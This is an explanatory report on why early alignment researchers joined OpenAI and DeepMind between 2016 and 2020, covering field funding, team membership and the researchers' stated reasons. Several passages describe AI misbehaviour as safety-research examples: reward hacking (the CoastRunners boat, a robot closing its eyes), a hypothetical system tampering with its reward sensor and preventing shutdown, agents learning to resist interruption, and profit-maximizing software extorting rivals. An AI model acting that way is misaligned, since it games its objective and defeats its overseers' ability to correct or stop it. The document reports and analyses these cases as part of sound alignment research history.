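# Why alignment researchers joined OpenAI and DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, and what they founded after leaving

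## Alignment research before 2016 and the choices open to a researcher

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers or users intend. The first organizations devoted to it appeared in the 2000s, and by the end of 2015 probably no more than a few dozen people worked on it full-time. Between 2016 and 2020, several of the best-known alignment researchers took jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were building some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Few founded their own research organizations. The labs may have hired the people who would otherwise have become founders. Testing this requires knowing how many people and how much money the field had in 2016, and what else a researcher could have done then.

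In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained in 2016 why the foundation Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. His example of the problem was a system that learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind had built such a system to play Atari games, with the game score as its reward, and it played many of them very well. A far more capable system of the same kind, operating outside a video game, could learn that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, fix the reading at its maximum, and stop anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. Formally, this is a correct solution to the problem its designers posed. Testing might never reveal this behavior, because a weaker system could not carry it out.

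Open Philanthropy, which later became the field's largest funder and is now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed the subject in August 2015. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that a very intelligent machine, though unlikely to misunderstand people, might pursue a precise but flawed goal too well. Alignment researchers look for ways to give a system the goal its designers intended and to notice when they have failed.

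In this report, a frontier lab is an organization that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, which for 2016 to 2020 means OpenAI and DeepMind. A safety team is the group inside a frontier lab whose main job is technical research on making AI systems safe or aligned. An independent organization does alignment research but neither builds frontier models nor belongs to a company that does. Most independent organizations are nonprofits, but a nonprofit can also be a frontier lab, as OpenAI was.

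### The field at the end of 2015

Nobody kept accounts of the field's spending. The best reconstruction is Sebastian Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the budgets of organizations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines. The totals are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.3 million for 2015 and $6.6 million for 2016. They include strategy, ethics and outreach as well as technical research, but leave out mainstream computer science that might have proved relevant. The industry share is the least certain part, because Farquhar estimated it by asking around about how much time individual company researchers spent on safety and assuming that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. About $700,000 of the 2015 total comes from this method, equivalent to a little over two full-time researchers.

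Headcounts are even less reliable. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there were about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2015, but acknowledges that this is too high. Its method assumes that every organization has had its present staff since the year it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the same number as in 2025. A commenter who was around in 2015 guessed that there were at most 30 people. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Soon after it came out, he guessed in an interview on the Oxford Martin School's website that "about six people" in the world were working on how to control a superintelligent machine.

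Farquhar's staffing figures help narrow this down, although they are for the end of 2016. They give seven research fellows at the largest group, three to four full-time equivalents at DeepMind (most of them hired in the last weeks of the year), and 0.5 to 1.5 each at OpenAI and at Google Brain, Google's other AI research group. That makes 11 to 14 people, not counting academics. Between ten and thirty people probably worked on the problem full-time at the end of 2015, with the number of technical researchers nearer the bottom of that range. The LessWrong author counted about 600 technical researchers by 2025.

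The field was so small that the career decisions of five or six people could change it substantially. It was also too small for a statistical test to show how hiring by labs affected the founding of organizations, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

The oldest of the groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its researchers worked mostly in mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy, and paid little attention to deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most recent progress in AI. MIRI raised about $1.2 million in 2014.

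Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was founded in 2005 and was part of Oxford University's philosophy faculty. Its staff studied humanity's large-scale prospects and did little technical work. That was starting to change in July 2015, when FHI and a Cambridge centre won a joint £1 million grant for research on machine intelligence. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), ends with a notice that FHI was hiring machine learning researchers.

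The £1 million came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that was then running the field's first grant competition, mostly with Elon Musk's money. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). Some of the projects were clearly alignment research, such as methods for AI systems to learn what people want by observing them. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI or with autonomous weapons.

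Applicants for FLI's grants had asked for nearly $100 million in total, about fourteen times what FLI gave out. Some were presumably relabelling work they already did, but academic interest still seems to have far exceeded the funding. The field lacked contact with the people who built AI. Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that researchers with expertise in machine learning were giving the problem very little attention, and a year later Karnofsky still saw little overlap between the staff of the safety organizations and mainstream AI researchers.

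### The two labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in Britain in September 2010. It had about 75 employees in December 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, and Google bought it a month later for £400 million, so anyone who joined in 2016 was joining a subsidiary of one of the world's largest companies.

OpenAI, by contrast, was a nonprofit research company. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) reported that donors had committed $1 billion, although the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. They promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to publish. In 2016 OpenAI applied to the US tax authorities for recognition as a tax-exempt charity (Mon Valley Independent, *Documents show OpenAI's long journey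 from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, 2024).

OpenAI was solely a nonprofit until March 2019, so a researcher who moved there from MIRI in 2016 stayed in the nonprofit sector. The researcher did leave the independent organizations, however, since OpenAI's purpose was to build advanced AI.

OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 because it needed more money. It announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff and remained under the control of the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond it. The founders wrote that they needed billions of dollars for computing and for people, and that they wanted to offer employees something like a startup's equity. OpenAI had been at a disadvantage from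 the start because many of its corporate rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Musk, the largest early donor, had also cut back his funding in 2018. OpenAI has since changed its structure again, and Bracy (2026) reports in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that by July 2026 the nonprofit held 26% of the company and still controlled its board. Neither structure existed in 2016, so it would be unfair to judge the people who joined then as if they had chosen the later company.

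### Four options in 2016

Someone who wanted to work on alignment in 2016 could go to an existing nonprofit (for technical work, that meant MIRI), find a place at a university, join a lab, or start something new.

The labs paid far more than the others. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to publish its top salaries, and its research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016 (Metz 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). MIRI's entire budget that year was $1.75 million. Sutskever was a star, so his pay is no guide to what a safety researcher earned. OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on pay and benefits for 52 employees, or about $135,000 each, and some of them worked there for only part of the year. DeepMind's 400 employees averaged $345,000 (Feldman 2017, *AI engineers commanding six figure salaries*). If MIRI's seven research fellows had split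 its whole budget, they would have received $250,000 each, less than DeepMind's average. For modelling purposes, Farquhar assumed that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, including overheads and computing as well as salary.

Still, machine learning researchers who chose OpenAI often gave up money to do so. It could not offer stock, and Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers several times higher. Large technology companies were paying AI specialists with little or no industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Universities could not match such sums, and researchers who chose a university or MIRI probably gave up more than those who chose OpenAI.

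The need for computing power depended on the research. MIRI's mathematical work needed very little, but experiments on deep learning systems needed a lot, and grant-funded academics were badly placed to run them. The average FLI grant was about $190,000 per team for up to three years, a little over half of what DeepMind spent on one average employee in one year. OpenAI's budget was also still limited. It spent about $11 million in its first year, of which less than $4 million went to everything other than staff, although Amazon's cloud division was among its donors.

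The choice of colleagues was less one-sided than it looks. Daniel Dewey, who had left a job at Google to work on AI risk at FHI, said in the same Oxford Martin School article as Bostrom that the best people to work with were still in academia and nonprofits, but that this could be changing. By 2016 it was changing for machine learning but not for alignment. Labs had some of the best machine learning researchers in the world, but almost nobody who worked on alignment. OpenAI ended the year with at most one and a half people doing so. MIRI had seven, but little expertise in deep learning. Universities had plenty of able people who had not thought much about alignment. Karnofsky's team spoke to 25 AI researchers in early 2016, most of them tenure-track academics or senior staff at private labs, and found them generally supportive, but few had spent significant time on the risks. Researchers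 could also work with a lab without joining it. In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published a joint paper on AI systems that do not learn to resist interruption.

Freedom is harder to compare, because each place restricted it differently. MIRI answered to no company, but it had a focused research agenda, and a newcomer who wanted to study neural networks would have fitted in poorly. Professors could in principle study anything, but Karnofsky thought the culture and institutions of academic AI gave them little incentive to work on alignment, and Bostrom blamed a "crackpot factor" for keeping academics away. University funding was also short-term, since the existing round of grants was due to end in 2018. OpenAI promised freedom to publish and freedom from commercial pressure. But neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had publicly committed to enlarging its safety team,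 as AI Impacts pointed out, and either lab could decide to shrink its team.

The founder of a new organization had complete freedom but started without a salary, computers or colleagues. The suspicion about hiring depends mostly on whether anyone would have funded such an organization, and the evidence from 2016 is mixed. Karnofsky was planning to make AI risk a major priority for a foundation that had more money than staff time, and he complained of seeing few grants that were ready to make. These were very good conditions for a founder seeking money. But Karnofsky also warned that it could be a long time before the foundation recommended large amounts, and the essay lists academic centers, calls for proposals, workshops and individual researchers as vehicles for technical work, but not new nonprofits. A researcher deciding in the spring of 2016 had to weigh an offer from a lab against a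 grant that might arrive in a year or two, if at all. Open Philanthropy's large grants to OpenAI and MIRI came only in 2017.

In February 2017, Farquhar noted that several key researchers had already left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI, and suspected that their moves had raised the field's spending by more than its output.

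## From 2016: who joined the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind

On 22 June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that they thought machine learning researchers could start on right away. The paper gave the field an agenda that did not depend on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. None of the six worked at DeepMind. Three went on to work on safety at OpenAI. Amodei moved there within weeks, Christiano became a full-time employee in 2017, and Olah followed later.

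"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the finished system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. Amodei and colleagues described five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Two of the problems arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. In the first, negative side effects, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the vase has no effect on its reward. In the second, reward hacking, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. In the third problem, the designer can recognize good work but cannot check it often enough. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object. Amodei and colleagues called this scalable oversight, a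 term researchers now also use for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily judge themselves.

The last two problems can occur even with the right objective, because the robot still has to learn. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting (unsafe exploration), or use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

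*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed specific remedies and experiments for problems such as a robot's unwanted side effects. An obvious remedy is to subtract from the robot's reward a penalty based on the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But the robot would then also try to stop changes it had not caused, including those made by people. A better version compares the future under the robot's actual behavior with the future if it did nothing. This fails too when doing nothing is itself harmful, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box. The paper left the problem open but proposed an experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a toy world full of vases, in a new layout each time, without being told to avoid breaking them. For scalable oversight, it proposed teaching a system to play Atari games while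 letting it see its reward only occasionally.

Six months later, Jack Clark and Amodei described an example of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, and had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

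Amodei explained the reasons for writing the paper in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He had followed the AI safety community for some time but found its discussions of utility functions and incentives too abstract to act on, and full of unstated assumptions. Machine learning researchers largely thought that AI safety was about machines maliciously turning on their creators. Amodei knew a more ordinary kind of failure from his work on speech recognition, where a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could understand Americans perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian accent. He wanted to find problems of this kind that would still matter for far more powerful systems, and to study them where experiments were already possible.

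A year after the paper, some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI accepted that safety work could begin right away, while others saw the work as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to advanced AI. Amodei conceded that the skeptics might turn out to be right.

### DeepMind's team

At least one person at DeepMind, Laurent Orseau, was working on safety before the company's safety group attracted any press attention. In June 2016, he and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published a paper about agents that can be switched off. An agent that receives no reward while it is off may learn to avoid being switched off. According to Timelines, the paper's framework guarantees that the agent won't learn this.

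The safety researchers who joined DeepMind had one of its founders as a colleague, because Shane Legg did safety research too. Legg, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic were the three DeepMind authors on a June 2017 paper with OpenAI about learning from human preferences.

Business Insider reported in November 2016 that DeepMind had hired Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Pedro Ortega for its AI safety group, but could not establish when the group had formed. Krakovna had been an engineer at Google and had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard. She had also already cofounded FLI, while working at the labs may have kept others from founding organizations. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and had applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making.

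Leike came to DeepMind after a short postdoctoral fellowship at FHI, where he remained a research associate. His doctoral work had been much closer to MIRI's mathematics than to DeepMind's experiments. It concerned AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and one of its results came from a collaboration with MIRI. He said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that the successes of deep reinforcement learning, including DeepMind's Go program, had persuaded him to change methods.

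By December 2019, Leike led one of three subteams in DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) His subteam worked on training agents with rewards learned from human feedback. Another studied agents' incentives in theory, and the third tried to work out how DeepMind's best existing agents made their decisions. DeepMind also had people working on related subjects such as fairness and robustness, as well as separate ethics and policy teams, so the size of its safety effort depends on which of these groups one counts.

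### OpenAI's team

Christiano started at OpenAI as an intern before Amodei joined in July 2016. In a *Team update* from the first half of that year, Brockman welcomed him as a Berkeley doctoral student who had written extensively about AI safety. A later *Team update*, from around January 2017, when OpenAI had 45 people, listed him among the former interns who had become full-time staff. The OpenAI Foundation says he led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021.

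Christiano was a theoretical computer scientist who had been writing about alignment for years, while Amodei was an established machine learning researcher. Amodei had a doctorate in physics from Princeton and had worked at Baidu and then at Google Brain.

When Wiblin visited in July 2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff. Amodei described the safety team as "myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due to start in a few weeks. Later in the interview he said three or four people were doing technical safety work, which may include the new recruit and people outside the team who helped. Tom Brown, a former startup chief technology officer, had just written the human preferences paper with Amodei, Christiano and the DeepMind researchers, but Amodei did not count him as part of the team.

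Amodei did not name the third person. It may have been Geoffrey Irving, whom he mentioned in the same interview as a friend working on theorem proving with neural networks. By May 2018 Irving had written a paper on AI safety with Amodei and Christiano.

Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI in the summer of 2018, after leaving a PhD at Stanford. He spent six weeks preparing for the interview, reading a paper or two a day from a list of 50 and reproducing a few of them in code (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *PhD or programming?*). MIRI, an independent organization, had also offered him a job. The usual path to DeepMind was slower. Jan Leike advised people who wanted to become research scientists there to do a PhD, and to publish at least one paper before starting it (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*).

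*Safety at OpenAI*, a talk by Irving (2019), describes the four subteams that made up the safety team in April 2019. Reflection worked on learning what people want by asking them questions, including ways for AI systems to help people judge the answers. Clarity tried to interpret what happens inside neural networks. Robustness dealt with failures that occur even when the objective is right. Foresight, where Danny Hernandez worked, studied how the performance of neural networks changes as they grow, partly to predict when AGI might arrive. OpenAI counted Foresight as safety, but research on how networks scale can also help people build more capable ones. OpenAI was also trying to hire social scientists, because Irving thought that learning from human judgement required studying the humans.

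Olah was still at Google Brain in July 2017 but had moved to OpenAI by early 2019, where he worked on interpreting neural networks. Beth Barnes, who later led the evaluation nonprofit METR, was working with Christiano at OpenAI by the end of 2019.

Catherine Olsson, a software engineer, had joined OpenAI after leaving a doctorate in computational neuroscience. By November 2018 she was at Google Brain, studying inputs designed to fool machine learning systems. Irving later left OpenAI for DeepMind, and Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021.

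### How many people this was

The table lists the best-documented members of the two teams. Dates are approximate except for Amodei's arrival.

| Person | Previous post | Lab | Dates there | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Researcher, Google Brain | OpenAI | July 2016 to late 2020 | Cofounder, Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, Berkeley | OpenAI | 2016 (intern); 2017 to 2021 | Founder, Alignment Research Center |
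| Victoria Krakovna | Engineer, Google; cofounder, FLI | DeepMind | From late 2016 | Still at DeepMind in 2020 |
| Jan Leike | Postdoctoral fellow, FHI | DeepMind | Late 2016 to about 2021 | Head of alignment, OpenAI |
| Pedro Ortega | Machine learning researcher | DeepMind | From late 2016 | Still at DeepMind in 2020 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher in theorem proving | OpenAI | By May 2018 to after April 2019 | DeepMind |
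| Daniel Ziegler | Doctoral student, Stanford | OpenAI | From mid-2018 | Redwood Research |
| Chris Olah | Researcher, Google Brain | OpenAI | By early 2019 to late 2020 | Cofounder, Anthropic |

Some of these researchers later worked at Anthropic, a frontier lab, or at the Alignment Research Center or Redwood Research, both nonprofits. None of the three existed in 2016. Ziegler was an early employee of Redwood, not a founder. Filan (2022) introduced him as the leader of its adversarial training team in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

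Good headcounts cover only the first year. Farquhar estimated that three to four people worked on safety at DeepMind and about one at OpenAI at the end of 2016. Amodei counted two at OpenAI in July 2017, or three to four on his looser definition. Three people at DeepMind co-wrote that summer's joint paper, so at least three there did some safety work, though one of them, Legg, was also helping to run the company.

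After that, only the structure of the teams is known. If each subteam had three to five members in 2019, OpenAI had 12 to 20 safety researchers and DeepMind had 9 to 15. These numbers are guesses, but probably about the right size. DeepMind had about 700 employees in March 2019, so its technical AGI safety team would have been at most about 2 percent of the company.

Amodei, Christiano, Krakovna, Leike and Ortega are the only people known to have joined the two safety teams in the twelve months from July 2016. But the field was so small that five people mattered a great deal. According to Farquhar's figures, the two labs together already employed about a third of the people working on the problem outside universities at the end of 2016.

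Most of the people in the table did not leave an independent organization to join a lab. Amodei, Olah and Krakovna came from Google, and Christiano and Ziegler came from doctoral programs. Leike had worked as a researcher at FHI, and Krakovna had helped found FLI. Both fit Farquhar's remark about departures to the labs, but nobody in the table came directly from MIRI. The labs therefore probably affected independent organizations less by taking their staff than by hiring people who might have founded new ones.

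At least five of the eight could plausibly have founded an organization instead. Amodei and Olah had led the field's most practical research agenda, Christiano had developed his own line of research, Krakovna had already cofounded a nonprofit, and Leike had a record in both theory and safety. Irving is a less clear case because his published work on safety began at OpenAI. Ziegler was only starting out in machine learning, and Ortega was not known for work on alignment. The suspicion that the labs absorbed the field's potential founders therefore applies mainly to five or six people.

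## The reasons researchers gave for joining a lab

Amodei, Christiano and Leike all explained in interviews what they thought a safety researcher gained by working at a lab, but they gave those interviews well after deciding to join. Amodei spoke in July 2017, a year after he moved to OpenAI. Leike spoke in March 2018, after more than a year at DeepMind, and again in December 2019. Christiano spoke in 2018, when he had been a full-time employee for over a year. People easily find reasons for a job they already have, and some of these interviews were also used to recruit. Wiblin worked for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that was coaching people to get jobs at places like OpenAI. Amodei and Leike both ended their interviews by inviting listeners to apply.

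The three men's reasons are still worth considering, because they differed in part and because Christiano had published the technical belief behind his argument in November 2016, around the time he joined OpenAI's permanent staff.

### Two jobs for a safety researcher

Christiano gave the fullest argument in 2018, when asked whether the best safety team needs to be in the organization with the best machine learning. He began by splitting the work into two jobs.

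One job is to develop the algorithms and analysis that would let someone build an aligned system. A researcher doing this needs colleagues who know machine learning, and so should work somewhere that does reasonably good machine learning research, though it does not have to be the leading lab.

The other job is to change how a particular AI project goes, for example by noticing that a planned training method is risky and getting the people in charge to use a different one. Where the researcher works matters a great deal for this job. Christiano thought that society's knowledge about alignment could in practice affect how very powerful AI was built only if people who had made alignment their career helped build it.

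Nobody in 2018 could know which organization would build a dangerous AI system. Christiano hoped researchers would not have to guess far in advance, and could develop the necessary understanding at any of the places that might plausibly build one. As the danger came closer, he expected safety researchers to feel more pressure to go where the most dangerous systems were, and labs to look harder for safety researchers. He thought the way researchers were distributed was acceptable for the time being.

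Christiano's view of competition made working inside a lab look more important. He thought AI was dangerous mainly because no developer could risk going slowly while others went fast, and guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. He also doubted that the first developer of a very capable system would have much of a lead. A lab with a small lead is unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes its systems much less useful. Bergal (2019) reported from a conversation with Christiano that he wanted to build aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones. A researcher has to know in some detail what competitors are building to design such systems.

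Christiano made this argument in general terms in 2018. In 2021, after leaving OpenAI, he connected it to his own career. He said he had stayed there so long largely because he wanted to help start a team that would apply the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would fail because people did a poor job under time pressure, even if the problem was not extraordinarily hard. He thought the best protection against that was a team with years of practice and good relations with its colleagues. If the problem did require big new ideas, the same team could find out where existing methods failed and put the new ones to use.

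This is a recollection, and the team he described existed by 2021, which may have made the plan look clearer than it had been. In 2018 he described his daily work as writing code, running experiments and working out what abilities researchers would need to build aligned AI in five, ten or twenty years. Most of that belongs to the first job, but nothing he said in 2018 contradicts the later account.

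### The forefront of AI and the value of experiments

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI generally believed safety researchers had to be "at the forefront of AI" to do their work at all, and that being there would also make it easier to build safety into the final system. The first claim is stronger than Christiano's view that reasonably good machine learning research was enough for developing technical understanding. The second is close to a claim Christiano made.

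Christiano's argument is a reason to join an existing lab, because if a company is going to build powerful AI, some of the people building it should be alignment researchers. OpenAI's argument is for creating a frontier lab for the sake of safety. Someone could accept Christiano's argument and still wish that nobody had started OpenAI.

Amodei gave more modest reasons for joining OpenAI. He thought it had many talented researchers and would be a good place to think about safety alongside existing AI research. He generally advised people to choose industrial labs over universities because the labs had more computing power and had recently been winning the competition for talent, though he admitted he was biased. He also said that his kind of safety work went best with cutting-edge machine learning.

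Amodei also spoke of a "magic of empiricism". He distrusted any line of work without experimental feedback, because long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality and the people doing the work could easily fool themselves. But results from experiments on weak systems may not apply to strong ones. His compromise was the approach he had taken in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was to test today's versions of lasting problems.

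Distributional shift was one of those problems. Google had trained its photo-captioning software mostly on pictures of white people and many pictures of animals, and the software labelled a Black person's photo of themselves as a gorilla. It gave no warning that the photo was unlike its training data. An AGI trained in a simulation could make the same sort of mistake when first used in the real world, with far worse results.

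Leike moved from FHI to DeepMind because he was turning from theory to experiments. He told Wiblin and Harris that experimental work on safety was underexplored and seemed easier to make progress on. He thought DeepMind was a better place to do it.

Leike explained the difficulty with theory to the Future of Life Institute in 2019. A theorist would like to prove how much training data a system of a given size needs to learn a task. Such proofs exist for systems that learn by trial and error in a world small enough for them to keep a separate record of every possible situation. In a larger world, a system has to estimate the value of situations it has never met, and the guarantees no longer hold. Even a linear estimate, the simplest kind, can go completely wrong with only two situations, and deep neural networks are far more complicated. Many clever people had tried for a long time to develop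 the missing theory, so Leike chose to experiment on systems that worked in practice.

By 2019 Leike also believed, partly for a technical reason, that alignment researchers should be part of whatever project built AGI. He expected alignment to come from the overall training procedure, meaning how the builders combined many learned components into one large system. If he was right, an outside group could not easily produce a solution and hand it over at the end. Leike had not mentioned this when he explained his move to DeepMind in 2018, so he may have come to believe it while he was there.

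In 2018 Leike had talked instead about the shortage of trained people. DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more researchers who were excited about safety and had a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience, but it could not find enough. He thought the field was much shorter of talent than of money. He also warned that people who tried early on to become independent safety researchers tended not to succeed, and advised them to learn research in a more established setting first. He named no cases, so it is hard to judge how many he had in mind, though in such a small field there can't have been many.

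### Prosaic alignment and the disagreement with MIRI

All of these reasons assume that researchers can learn about dangerous future AI systems by studying today's. Christiano argued for this assumption in November 2016. He considered the possibility that people would build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, by giving existing methods more computing power and adjusting the details. He called this "prosaic" AGI, and aligning it is called prosaic alignment. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent and argued that this was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research, though he did not claim it was the most likely future.

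Christiano illustrated the danger with a business run by software that its owners have trained by trial and error to maximize profit. Profit is easy to measure, so the software can become extremely good at earning it. It might do so by making cheaper widgets, but it might also influence governments or extort rivals. The owners and the law can control the software while it is weak. Once it is stronger than they are, the owners need it to pursue what they actually want, and in 2016 nobody knew how to write code for that. Companies could agree to use only restricted systems, but any company that broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

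Christiano argued that there is a limit to how much researchers can gain by waiting until the details of advanced AI are known. Suppose the right alignment method depends entirely on some unknown fact, such as the system's basic design, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. A researcher who works on that possibility now has a chance *p* of working on the right thing, so knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most 1/*p* times as productive. If *p* is one quarter, waiting makes each hour of work at most four times as productive.

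But he guessed that an hour of alignment work would be perhaps ten times as valuable if advanced AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. AI that arrived early would also be more likely to be prosaic, because researchers would have less time to discover a different approach. Together, these guesses favor starting immediately, on systems like the ones OpenAI and DeepMind were building.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. They thought the most promising way to build an aligned system was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that people who reached AGI without that understanding would be in serious trouble. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that no solution exists, because that requires ruling out every method anyone might think of, and nobody had an argument nearly that strong. If the problem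 was impossible, he wanted to find out early, because strong evidence might persuade AI researchers to try another approach or to take international coordination seriously.

Christiano and MIRI disagreed on other questions too. Christiano told Bergal that researchers' failure to solve many safety problems was little evidence that the problems were hard, because people had not been trying for long. He also rejected a popular analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced creatures who want many other things. He thought that people could probably breed animals slightly smarter than humans that were still friendly and docile, if they tried. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he and MIRI also defined success differently. MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next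 generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans had been in when they built them.

Someone who agreed with MIRI had little reason to join a lab. Neither practice with deep learning nor the lab's experts would help much with the missing theory, and every advance the lab made would leave less time to develop it. Influence over the final system would also be worth less, because an insider would have no safe version to recommend and could only try to persuade the lab to stop. The choice between a lab and an independent organization therefore depended partly on a technical question that nobody could settle in 2016.

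The two camps overlapped somewhat. At MIRI, Taylor et al. (2016) drew on Christiano's writing and described eight areas of research on aligning advanced machine learning systems, many of which already interested mainstream researchers. They insisted that a solution had to work on systems far more capable than any that existed. Amodei did not rule out that MIRI's work might prove productive. He thought mathematical methods would be more useful once people understood how they fitted with neural networks, and he rejected the idea that catastrophe was the default outcome.

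### Which of the reasons required a lab

Researchers did not need to join a lab to have good machine learning colleagues. Amodei praised university groups in Montreal, Berkeley and Stanford, and said that OpenAI collaborated with Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and took interns from it. An independent organization close to one of these groups, or on good terms with a lab, could have had most of what Christiano wanted for the first job.

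Wanting to run experiments was a reason to join a lab only if the project needed more computing power than a nonprofit could buy.

Leike's point about training is a reason for people who are still learning to join a lab or a good doctoral program, but not a reason for a trained researcher to stay at a lab. If skilled people were scarcer than money, as Leike believed, somebody with his skills should have found it fairly easy to get funding for a new group, and the group could have trained others. But it would have had to recruit from the same small pool as DeepMind, which was already struggling to hire.

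Only the second of Christiano's two jobs clearly required someone inside, and his 2018 argument doesn't fully explain why a researcher needed to be there in 2017. If the important decisions were years away and researchers could move to the right project later, they could have worked elsewhere until then. He filled this gap in 2021 by arguing that a team takes years to learn the work and earn its colleagues' trust, so it has to start well before anyone needs it. That seems right, although an outsider with a strong reputation might have been able to join late and still be heard.

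The argument also supports having some safety researchers in each lab, but it is much less useful for deciding how many. The second or third safety researcher at OpenAI could make a large difference, but one more would have added less in 2019, when the team was much bigger. Christiano therefore had a considerably stronger case for joining than someone deciding three years later who had a good idea for an independent organization.

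Finally, an insider is useful only if the lab's leaders listen when safety conflicts with speed or money. In 2017 and 2018, researchers could only hope they would, because neither lab had yet built anything dangerous enough to test this.

### Objections at the time

Within days of OpenAI's launch, critics, including Alexander (2015) in *Should AI Be Open?*, objected to its plan to share research freely. Alexander argued that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, sharing it stops any one owner from becoming too powerful. But if it improves suddenly and is hard to control, sharing gives the most careless person the same access to it as everyone else. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that people had misunderstood the name. As he understood it, "open" meant that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once researchers had solved the safety problems.

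The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) made the most direct attack on the decision to work at OpenAI in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was leading toward superintelligence. If it was, OpenAI had started a race that would keep DeepMind from stopping to check its work, as it could have done with a comfortable lead, and OpenAI's publications would help others join in. If it was not, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was taking money, attention and recruits from organizations like MIRI and FHI that worked on the real problem. People who became worried about AI would look for a way to help and find a lab doing ordinary AI research.

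The second half of this argument is an early version of the suspicion that labs held back independent organizations. Hoffman mentioned Christiano, a former housemate and one of the most careful thinkers about AI safety he knew. He did not doubt that Christiano was doing real safety work, but he could not see why it belonged in the same organization as research on making AI more capable. He said he had found nobody willing to defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. One commenter suggested that more people like Christiano might together gain enough influence to steer OpenAI toward safety. Hoffman thought this could work only if it became common knowledge that no credible person believed the original plan had been good for long-term safety.

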